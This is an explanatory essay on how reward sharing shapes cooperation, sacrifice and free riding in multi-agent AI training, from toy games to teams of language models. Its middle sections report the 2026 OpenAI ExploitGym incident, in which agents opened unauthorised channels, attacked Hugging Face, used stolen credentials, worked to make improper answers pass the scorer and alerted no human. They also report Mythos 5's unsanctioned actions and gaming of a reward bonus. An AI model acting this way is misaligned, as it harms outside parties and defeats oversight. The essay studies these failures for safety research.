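$$r_i = \left(1-\tau+\frac{\tau}{n}\right)\rho_i + \frac{\tau}{n}\sum_{j \neq i}\rho_j$$

Suppose an action costs the agent $c$ and brings its teammates a total benefit $B$. The action raises the agent's reward if

$$wB > c, \qquad \text{where } w = \frac{\tau}{n-(n-1)\tau}$$

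The weight $w$ is the value of a teammate's point relative to one of the agent's own.

Suppose five agents work on separate problems, each with a 50% chance of success, and each success is worth 1. If one agent neglects its own problem to help the others, its chance falls to 10% and each teammate's rises to 70%. The expected value from its own problem falls by $c = 0.4$, the total from its teammates' problems rises by $B = 0.8$, and the expected number of solved problems rises from 2.5 to 2.9.

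| Team spirit, $\tau$ | Weight on a teammate, $w$ | Expected reward for own work | Expected reward for helping | Rise each teammate needs for the helper to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | No rise is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 60 points, which is impossible |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 22.5 points |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10 points |

Training reinforces the sacrifice only when $\tau$ is above the break-even point of $5/6$, or about 0.83. Below that, it discourages the sacrifice even though the team would gain. With full sharing, training reinforces any sacrifice, however large, if the others gain even slightly more in total than the individual loses.

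The condition $wB > c$ has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology. Under that rule, natural selection can favour an act that harms the animal performing it if the benefit to a relative, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the harm. In the example, the break-even value of $w$ is one half, which is also the relatedness of full siblings.

The analogy to relatives can mislead when the agents are copies of one network, because sharing every weight is not enough to select for sacrifice under an ordinary policy gradient. The copies must also share the reward. If the algorithm credits each copy's actions only with that copy's own reward, a copy that sacrifices reward to help others gets a low reward, which makes its helpful actions less likely. The rewards of the copies it helped reinforce only their own actions.

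Rosseau and colleagues built relatedness into the reward of their agents, which cooperated only with sufficiently close relatives. Cooperating changed an agent's reward by $hb - c$, where $h$ is the share of genes the two agents have in common, $b$ is the partner's benefit and $c$ is what the agent gives up. The agents therefore learned to cooperate when $hb > c$, which is Hamilton's rule. Team spirit applies one weight to the whole team, while $h$ differs from pair to pair, so an agent can cooperate with two others that defect against each other.

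In a second experiment, the agents could not recognise their partners and had to use the same strategy with all of them. Rosseau and colleagues placed 64 agents in eight communities of eight, whose members had identical genes, and gave each agent about nine neighbours. Cooperation was more common when most neighbours came from the same community and when the benefit was large relative to the cost. Cooperators therefore also cooperated with any unrelated neighbours, since they had only one strategy. A reward for helping relatives can produce agents that help strangers if nothing in training requires them to tell the two apart.

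### Idle agents and noisy credit

Sharing rewards makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped. Suppose the raw rewards of five agents vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a good action adds $\delta$ to one agent's raw reward. If that agent keeps its own reward, it must detect an effect of $\delta$ against noise of $\sigma$. If every agent instead receives the team average, the effect shrinks to $\delta/5$ but the noise only to $\sigma/\sqrt5$. The agent then needs about five times as many episodes to learn the same thing, or about fifty times as many in a team of fifty.

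An agent that does nothing in a winning episode receives the same reward as the teammates that won it. The effect of this unearned reward averages out over many episodes, so if the agent's idleness makes no difference to the result, training neither strengthens nor removes it. Training does strengthen idleness when the team does worse because of the agent's clumsy attempts to help.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes the "lazy agent" problem, using the example of a two-player football team rewarded for goals. Once one player shoots better than the other, a shot by the weaker player is usually worse for the team, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. An agent that sees only part of the field may also be rewarded for something a teammate did out of sight, and training then reinforces whatever the agent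 happened to be doing.

Their remedy is to learn how to divide the credit. An action-value function, $Q$, estimates the future reward that follows from an action. Sunehag and colleagues approximate the team's $Q$ by a sum with one part for each of the $d$ agents:

$$Q\big((h^1,\dots,h^d),(a^1,\dots,a^d)\big) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d}\tilde Q_i(h^i,a^i)$$

Each part $\tilde Q_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s observations $h^i$ and action $a^i$. Training adjusts the sum to predict the team reward, so each part tends to account for the rewards that its agent's observations and actions can explain. After training, each agent can act alone by choosing the action with the highest $\tilde Q_i$.

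Across seven versions of three small two-player games, with ten runs of each, this method did much better than independent learners or a single controller for both players. In Fetch, where the players carried items back to a base, each $\tilde Q_i$ rose shortly before that player's deliveries, although the reward was the same whichever player delivered. In the version with one narrow corridor, one player still became lazy unless the two shared network weights.

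More accurate credit should also make self-sacrifice easier to learn. In Checkers, another of the games, one player earns the team 10 points for each apple it eats and loses the team 10 for each lemon, while the other player earns or loses only 1. Lemons stand between the players and the apples. The team does best if the second player eats those lemons and leaves the apples to its partner, but the second player could hardly learn this from its own points alone.

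### Who gets paid in teams of language models

Developers of language-model teams must also choose how much reward to share. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) share all of it in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MAGRPO, adapts GRPO to a team by calculating one advantage for each joint attempt and using it to update every agent.

In one experiment, two models with 3 billion parameters each wrote a Python program together without communicating. One wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function. On problems chosen because they could be divided, untrained models working in parallel scored 40.1% on the programs' tests, and the trained models scored 71.2%. A single untrained model with 7 billion parameters scored 63.4%. The agents also developed roles that nobody had assigned. For example, sometimes the helper function did the core work and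 the main function added a backup in case the helper failed.

The reward included a bonus if the main function made proper use of the helper. On a standard set of problems, some of which were too simple to divide, the bonus encouraged sham cooperation in which the main function merely wrapped the helper, so one agent could do all the work and both would receive the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that MAGRPO does not directly address free riding.

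*Stronger-MAS* (2025) uses a mixed reward, $\alpha r^{\text{team}} + r_i^{\text{loc}}$, much like OpenAI Five's. The second term scores how well the agent performs its own role. If one agent writes code and another writes tests, the team term is the program's pass rate on trusted tests.

Other systems have a hierarchy, in which a lead agent, or orchestrator, divides up the task and subagents carry out the pieces. In M-GRPO, the method of Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, the main agent earns reward for a correct and properly formatted final answer. A subagent's reward is

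$$\beta_1 r_{\text{format}} + \beta_2 r_{\text{correct}}^{\text{main}} + \beta_3 r_{\text{expert}}$$

The middle term of the subagent's reward copies the main agent's reward for correctness, and the last term is another language model's rating of how well the subagent did its task. Every subagent call made in producing a correct answer gets the same middle term, even a search that found nothing useful. The rating can correct for this only to the extent that the model giving it detects which calls were unhelpful.

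*WideSeek-R1* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to search for information with up to ten subagents at a time. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, uses a method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), which instead keeps the subagents frozen during training.

| Method | Who learns | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO | Every agent | The team's joint result |
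| Stronger-MAS | Every agent | The team's result plus the agent's own role |
| M-GRPO | Main agent and subagents | Main agent: its final answer. Subagent: the main agent's correctness, its own format and its rated quality |
| WideSeek-R1 | Lead agent and subagents | Apparently the lead agent's result, for both |
| PARL | Orchestrator only | Mainly the result of the whole task; subagents receive no training reward |

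These arrangements can select for different kinds of helpfulness. A subagent rewarded for the orchestrator's success submits no answer of its own, so it gives up little by taking on a search that will probably fail. Doing what the orchestrator asks is usually enough, even if the subagent doesn't understand the overall plan, so training may teach it to help by following other agents' instructions. In the five-agent example, each agent has its own score to lose, and full sharing rewards it for weighing that loss against the group's gain, so it may learn to help when the benefit looks large enough.

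*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article by Anderson for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses an incident that year in which OpenAI agents meant to work separately coordinated a cyberattack. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes subagent training did much to make the agents defer to one another. This explanation would not apply to PARL's subagents, because PARL does not train them.

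### When the cost stays private

When agents fully share both the benefits of effort and the resources it uses, none has an incentive to shirk, and laziness is a failure of learning. The incentive appears when agents share the benefits but each uses its own resources, such as a limited budget of tokens. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem, known as moral hazard in teams, in 1982. A small effort benefits the team if the extra output is worth more than the resources used. But an agent that receives a share $\alpha$ of the team's output gains only if $\alpha$ times the extra output is worth more than those resources. In a team of five with equal shares, an effort must produce output worth more than five times the resources used before any member has reason to make it.

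*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned the theory into a text game. Each of two agents must choose an option from its own list. The options have visible values, but one is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can answer an unrelated question for a reward of 0.35, or give up some reward, normally 0.10, to discover its partner's hazard and then post an anonymous warning. A correct final choice earns 0.15, and the team earns 0.50 only if both agents choose the best safe option.

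Malenfant isolated the incentive by scripting the partner so that the team succeeded if the model investigated and failed if it didn't. He varied the fee $k$ and the model's share $\alpha$ of the team reward. The model's private gain from investigating was $2 \times \alpha \times 0.50 - 0.35 - k$, so it gained only if $\alpha$ exceeded $0.35 + k$. At the normal fee, the model needed more than 45% of the team reward. Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine fees, and three models switched between not investigating and investigating close to the predicted threshold.

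| Model | Average error in the switching point | Investigated when it lost 0.05 by doing so | Investigated at break-even | Investigated when it gained 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

Investigating was better for the pair in every case, but Sol and Nemotron stopped protecting the partner as soon as doing so left them slightly worse off. Claude Fable 5 investigated in 97.9% of the decisions where it would lose by doing so, and Opus in 46.3%. Both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in their explanations they sometimes prioritized keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

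Fable's generosity did not carry over to the full game, where no partner was scripted. It investigated only 5.6% of the time at a fee of 0.15 and never at 0.40, and its teams failed at every fee. Sol's teams always succeeded at the normal fee. A ranking of the models by selflessness would therefore depend on which version of the game the evaluator used. Malenfant tested finished models and stated the payoffs to them, so the results show how closely some models follow an incentive, but they don't show that shared-reward training created the tendency. Withholding help was also consistent with the private objective the game assigned.

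Malenfant did study optimisation in another experiment, in which an automatic method called GEPA rewrote a model's prompts to raise the game's overall score. For one model, Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of investigation fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the original game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, and the new prompts included an instruction to take the next highest. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. With its original prompts, Muse succeeded 89.1% of the time in the first of these tests and 100% in the second. Rewarding the team's result had selected for a shortcut that made warnings unnecessary, and the agents stopped giving them.

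GEPA also produced three sets of prompts for Opus, all of which achieved 100% success. One set led the model to investigate every time and still worked in both altered games. The other two sets relied on the shortcut and failed just as Muse's had.

### Paying for contribution

Training can instead reward each agent for the difference it made. Malenfant's own method, CREDIT, optimises prompts on sets of games that look identical but have different hidden hazards. It replays each game with and without the investigation, and gives credit only if investigating improved the result in every version, after costs. With CREDIT, Muse and Opus learned to investigate, warn and heed warnings with complete success, including in the altered games. Smaller open models still often failed to use warnings.

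Sunehag and colleagues discuss an older idea, "difference rewards", which give each agent the team's result minus what the team would have achieved without that agent. In the five-agent example, the four teammates alone would solve 2.0 problems on average. An agent that works on its own problem raises the total to 2.5 and receives 0.5, while one that helps its teammates instead raises it to 2.9 and receives 0.9. A reward that accurately reflects each agent's contribution therefore favors the sacrifice, and it is much less noisy than a team average.

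It is often hard to know what would have happened otherwise. CREDIT can replay a short game, but a developer can seldom rerun a month of research without one of the researchers. Some methods estimate each agent's contribution instead. The orchestration survey describes one that uses Shapley values, which average what an agent adds across the combinations of teammates it could join. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another, LLM-MCA, in which a frozen language model reads the record of an episode and assigns each agent a number for every step.

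When rewards depend on an estimate of each agent's contribution, an agent can earn more by looking useful as well as by being useful. Anderson expects this to encourage free riding, false claims of credit and efforts to hide work so that others can't take credit for it. He gives the example of automated research in which every agent can see the changes the others make to shared code. If training reinforces whichever agent seems to have contributed most, agents may learn to make their own changes hard to follow. This is a prediction, and he cites no experiment in which it has happened.

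Rewarding agents for how they compare with their teammates creates a stronger conflict. Suppose each of the five agents receives its own score minus the average of the other four. Helping now lowers the helper's reward by 0.6, because its own score falls by 0.4 and the others' average rises by 0.2. Sabotage that lowers each teammate's chance of success by 20 percentage points raises the saboteur's reward by 0.2.

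Ordinary GRPO creates a mild version of this incentive because it compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The comparison is harmless while the attempts are separate. If they share a workspace, a hint that helps another attempt succeed raises the average and lowers the advantage of the attempt that gave the hint.

A developer could add another language model as a grader to look for sabotage and false credit. Anderson doubts this would be enough, because as long as the behaviour correlates with high reward, training also favours subtler forms that the grader misses.

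## Cooperation that spread beyond its intended setting: the 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to work alone began to act as a team. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a piece of software. Each agent had its own task and its own score, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined an attack that gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

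The fullest account of how the agents treated one another is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work at the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90% of the activity on the agents' message board. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and multi-agent collaboration, among other things, and never intended to release it.

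The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the analysis to agents running on Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators caught these agents making errors and adopting the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The resulting anecdotes may make the agents they describe look better coordinated or better intentioned than they were.

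### A team that nobody had assembled

The main message board began on the evening of July 8, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents that found the board often expressed great excitement in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A few hours before the main board began, other agents had started a smaller one that its founder did not know about. OpenAI had erased an even older board on July 6, when it rebuilt the system agents had used to exchange notes since May. Since agents had arrived at the same idea several times, the main board was probably more than one agent's lucky discovery.

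On July 9, a second agent with the same task as the founder, but a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and started assigning work to others, though nobody had appointed it. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often delegated parts of the work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents specialised in particular lines of research, maintained shared tools or recruited volunteers. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

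The agents also developed rules for shared resources, with messages such as HOLD and VETO. In one case, a file that a team relied on disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked up how another agent had handled a similar absence, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules didn't always work this well. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a riskier plan, and some agents overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to pause. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent a message. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

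Most agents shared what they found even when sharing had no clear benefit for their own task. Explicit exchanges of favours were rare, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding. Some agents kept helping when they had little left to gain. One had already extracted the answer to its own task and used it to check a method that the others hoped to use. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra confirmed that some agents had solved their tasks legitimately and still helped the group.

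### Experiments that could cost an agent its score

Some of the group's research required an agent to risk its own run. The self-appointed coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer announced a test that might crash it permanently and promised to report the result, but no report came. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents concluded that the crash was permanent and warned everyone against repeating the test. On another occasion, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, the most in any five-minute interval for many hours. Just afterward, an agent called for a halt to an experiment that several volunteers were running on themselves. The investigators did not have time to confirm that the experiment had caused the seven agents to stop.

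It is hard to judge how much these agents were giving up. Many believed their own score was already lost, because they had seen an improperly obtained answer and expected the scorer to disqualify them. A recruiter told one reluctant volunteer that it had no score left to lose and that its sacrifice would save hundreds of others. An agent with a very large remaining budget also hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Under the condition $wB > c$ from the previous section, an agent that thinks it has almost nothing to lose ($c$ close to zero) will help if it gives the others' benefit any weight at all. Sacrifices like these are therefore weak evidence that the agents were highly altruistic.

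Agents that still had something to lose are more informative, and they behaved differently from one another. Several that were about to submit their answers took an extra risk to gather information that would reach the board only after they had shut down. One described this as altruistic. The agent that had first proposed such experiments also prepared one, but cancelled it minutes before submitting because it estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10% and thought the board already had enough evidence.

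The agents were also wrong about the scorer, which did not check how they got their answers. Agents that thought they had nothing to lose could still have earned full marks. The group's main project, a general way to make improper answers look legitimate, was therefore pointless. The agents had not finished it by July 13, although Wijk and colleagues think they reached some technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

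### Agents that refused or objected

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did.

Not every agent cooperated fully. Wijk and colleagues describe one that identified the activity as malicious and did not take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes others that withdrew, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Another could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face machines and decided not to, though it kept using stolen credentials.

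Deference to the group also occasionally held agents back. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), so it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

No agent alerted a human. The investigators' search found only three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one. A few agents raised their concerns with the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

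### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to training in which models were allowed to work together. For some training tasks, the company gives a model a collaboration tool for starting a few subagents and exchanging information with them. OpenAI believes that models generalised from this experience and, in rare cases, began to look for collaborators when the tool was switched off.

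These contacts often started by accident. An agent left a note in shared storage, as a reminder to itself or to test the system, and a second agent found it and inferred that others were present. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a message asking others to upload it. According to OpenAI, training then reinforced the use of improvised channels. The research model behind most of the July activity had trained during the weeks when an unauthorised board was available, so in July it may have been repeating practised behaviour as well as generalising from the official tool.

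OpenAI later searched the chains of thought from one of the training runs that contributed to this model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, while the more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. If training had rewarded contact with other agents in general, the overall rate should have risen too. Training may have strengthened only the exchanges that helped agents solve their tasks. Alternatively, the model may have become more capable and made better use of channels it would have tried anyway.

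The reward data could help to separate these readings. OpenAI could compare attempts at the same task to see whether those with serious communication received more reward, which would be a positive covariance in the terms of Price's equation. It has published no such comparison. It has also not reported training a similar model without the collaboration tool, which would be the most direct test of its explanation.

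The outside investigators could not make up for this. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the model's training from their report. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so the investigators could not run experiments on it.

### Why an agent would help a stranger

Even if OpenAI is right about the collaboration tool, "generalisation from teamwork" could mean either that the agents learned to care about the group's results or that they learned to do as they were told.

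Group reward would explain the apparent altruism most directly. OpenAI used it for OpenAI Five and may have done something similar with language models. Agents trained this way, like those in the five-agent example, should volunteer without being asked, weigh the group's gain against their own loss, and keep helping after finishing their own tasks. This prediction fits the agents that took risks with their final submissions, those that had already solved their tasks, and the one that compared the value of its experiment's information with the risk and cancelled it. But OpenAI has not disclosed its reward scheme, so nobody outside the company knows whether the agents ever shared a reward. The many volunteers who thought their scores were lost don't show whether group reward was the cause, because almost any inclination to help would have been enough for them to volunteer.

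Subagent training may teach agents to obey whatever instructions they find. If this explains the sacrifices, an agent's willingness to sacrifice itself should depend on who asks and how insistently, and hardly at all on how much the group would gain. Some of the July episodes seem to fit this explanation. One agent paused after concluding that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Another agent had promised to sacrifice its run because it thought it should "obey collective". It later tried to delay the experiment by two hours, but appears to have given in when a recruiter reminded it of its promise.

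OpenAI concluded that its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with, and it is building training environments to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. But obedience can't be the whole explanation, because neither the founder of the board nor the agent that made itself coordinator had anyone to obey. The first agents to take risks with their final submissions were following up another agent's suggestion, and no recruiter was pressing them.

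A simpler possibility is that the agents were seeking reward on tasks they could not solve alone. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents also joined the board more often when they had larger reasoning budgets, which gave them more time to try unusual approaches.

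The agents' stated motives mostly fit this explanation. Wijk and colleagues had Sol label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several for each agent. According to these labels, which they did not check closely, 97 agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour.

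Reward seeking also explains some of the generosity. A general way to satisfy the scorer would have helped every stuck agent, so an agent could benefit from sharing a discovery. But an agent that cared only about its own score should have stopped contributing once it finished its task, and it had no reason to collect information that would arrive after it shut down. More agents should also have tried to use the others' work without contributing.

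The agents may also have imitated one another. If so, more agents should have joined as they saw others taking part, and they should have cited their peers as a justification. One agent reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". On the morning of July 11, participation in the attack rose quickly from about 20% of the agents on the board, and it eventually passed 90%. The rise began when an agent confirmed that it had obtained data from Hugging Face's servers. This timing weakens the evidence for imitation, because agents that cared only about their scores would also have switched to a promising method. Copies of the same model reading the same messages could also reach the same decision without influencing one another.

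Anderson gives another reason to doubt imitation as an explanation. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have helped them justify something they were inclined to do anyway. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and the rest might have been harder to recruit.

Reward seeking on impossible tasks best explains which agents came to the board and what they worked on. It does not explain why they gave so much away or took orders from strangers. Training in teamwork seems to have contributed to that behavior. The transcripts contain good examples of concern for the group and of obedience, but they don't show which was more common, and written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why an agent acted. An experiment could distinguish concern from obedience by giving agents a real chance of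 success on their own tasks. Agents that value the group's results should then offer unrequested help, while obedient agents should comply even with requests that benefit no one.

In a later test on ExploitGym, OpenAI also found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production instructions and software. The test did not measure cooperation, so the agents might still have sought one another out.

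### The UK report on Mythos 5

A smaller case later that month involved a model from another developer, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks and had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the activity came from a single Mythos 5 agent, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere.

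One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Like OpenAI's agents, these were supposed to be working independently. But AISI doesn't describe a division of labour like the one among OpenAI's agents, or any agent risking its own result for another. Offering to collaborate may have been a way to get help, and using an existing account saves work. The case therefore supports the reward-seeking explanation more than the group-reward one.

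Impossible tasks may have played a part here too. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI doubts that this fully explains the behavior, because in other runs the agent acted the same way despite having the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were affecting the real world.

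Mythos 5 also cooperated in unsanctioned ways, so the behavior is not unique to OpenAI's models. But this comparison is not enough to establish whether teamwork training is necessary for it. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, in which case the two cases may share a cause. If it doesn't, agents may learn to seek out collaborators simply because doing so helps them complete difficult tasks, which Anderson would find more worrying.

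## Familiar partners and rival groups: helping insiders, exploiting outsiders

Nearly all the agents in the July incident were copies of one model, so we can't tell from the transcripts how readily they would have helped a different kind of agent. Research on smaller systems offers more evidence of how agents come to treat insiders and outsiders differently. Training partners may develop a private code that strangers can't read. The reward may set one team against another. Or agents may learn to respond to a label, such as a colour or a group name. All three can produce agents that do well with their own kind and badly with everyone else. The cause still matters, because an agent with a private code may be trying to help a stranger who can't understand it.

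### Codes that strangers can't read

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull a lever without consulting each other, and both receive a point if they pick the same one. Agents that train together soon settle on a lever, say the fourth, because once one of them starts to favour it, the other scores more often by pulling it too. The seventh lever would work just as well, and another pair may settle on that one. If agents from the two pairs then play together, they score nothing.

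If one lever pays only 0.9, self-play still settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1 and earns the full point in training. But a separately trained partner has only a one-in-nine chance of having settled on the same lever, so the expected reward with that partner is 0.11. Choosing the odd lever would have earned them 0.9, because both players can identify it without prior agreement.

In self-play, training looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint reward, $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, instead maximises

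$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two identical levers, and $\phi$ is one of them chosen at random. Since the relabelling keeps changing, an agent can't rely on "the fourth lever" meaning the same thing to its partner. It has to find a strategy that works however its partner chooses among equivalent options.

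Hu and colleagues tested the idea on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team scores up to 25 points by playing cards of five colours in the right order, and loses a life for each card played out of order. Players can use a turn to give a hint about the colour or rank of a partner's cards. Hints can also carry private meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair for whom "blue" means "play your leftmost card".

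For each of four training methods, Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with different random starts and network designs. They compared how well each agent scored with its training partner and in cross-play, where separately trained agents play together. The basic method was SAD, at the time the strongest form of self-play for Hanabi. The "card prediction" versions also trained the agent to predict whether its own cards were playable.

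| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The training scores are almost identical, so nobody could have used them to predict which agents would fail with unfamiliar partners. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second". Other-play removed many such codes, but one agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which means the same thing however the colours are swapped.

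Conventions seem to be worth about three points in Hanabi. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trained agents to play without them, and these agents scored 20.92 with their own partners, compared with 24 for the best self-play agents. Training will reinforce conventions for that small gain unless it includes partners who don't know them.

In a trial with 20 members of a board-game club, people averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With a leading self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random start. Its score with agents trained in nearly the same way was therefore a poor predictor of its score with people.

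None of this is hostility, because players in Hanabi share one score and an agent that confuses its partner loses as much as the partner does. A stranger who learned the code would get the same help as the original partner. We would have evidence of hostility only if the agent could help an outsider, knew how, and held back.

### Cooking with people

Hanabi is an extreme case because so much depends on hints. In Overcooked, a video game about two cooks preparing and delivering soups, both players see the whole kitchen but still have to divide the work. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents on a simple version of the game and paired them with a model that imitated human play. Agents from self-play and population-based training did very well when paired with themselves, but with the human model they did much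 worse than agents that had trained with it. The pattern was similar but weaker with real people.

Collecting human data is slow and expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) avoided the need for it with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained a set of partners by self-play and saved copies of each from earlier in training, when it was less skilled. Then they trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. This agent scored higher with unfamiliar agents and with people than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model of human play. People also strongly preferred it as a partner. Having many partners is not enough by itself. Hu and colleagues had trained a population of agents for Hanabi, and those agents still failed in cross-play.

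Partners trained through self-play also miss some of the preferences people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so all the practice partners learn to cook onions. Because the Fictitious Co-Play agent never trained with a partner that wanted tomatoes, it ruins the soup when a person prefers them, which looks like sabotage.

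Later methods deliberately add variety to training. In a study with 25 people, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that CoMeDi, which was trained on several different conventions, was the only one of four agents to beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners, and its method, CECP, outperformed CoMeDi, Fictitious Co-Play and other baselines in tests that included 73 human participants. So private codes are a fairly tractable problem, at least in a small kitchen with a shared goal.

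### Rewards that set teams against each other

A team contest, by contrast, gives agents a reason to make outsiders worse off. In work published in 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams each tried to carry the other's flag back to base while protecting their own. The agents saw only the screen and the game's points, and played about 450,000 games on maps that changed each game. They learned to guard their base, to wait in the enemy's base for its flag to reappear, and to follow a teammate around the map.

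In a tournament with 40 human players, the agents won more often than strong humans did, and people rated them as more collaborative than human teammates. They did better with strangers than the Hanabi agents did, probably in part because their teammates and opponents in training came from the same population. An agent might face a co-player in one game and play alongside it in the next, so loyalty to particular agents would have been useless. Training instead rewarded helping current teammates to beat the other side.

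OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows the two halves of this reward more clearly. At each step, every hider gained a point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them, so a hider had as much to gain from protecting a teammate as from protecting itself. The seekers received the opposite reward, so each team could gain only at the other's expense.

The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then used ramps to climb over the walls, so the hiders began to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to reach the shelter, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes too. The agents received no specific reward for using boxes or ramps, or for teamwork. Helping teammates and obstructing opponents were both ways to earn the same points.

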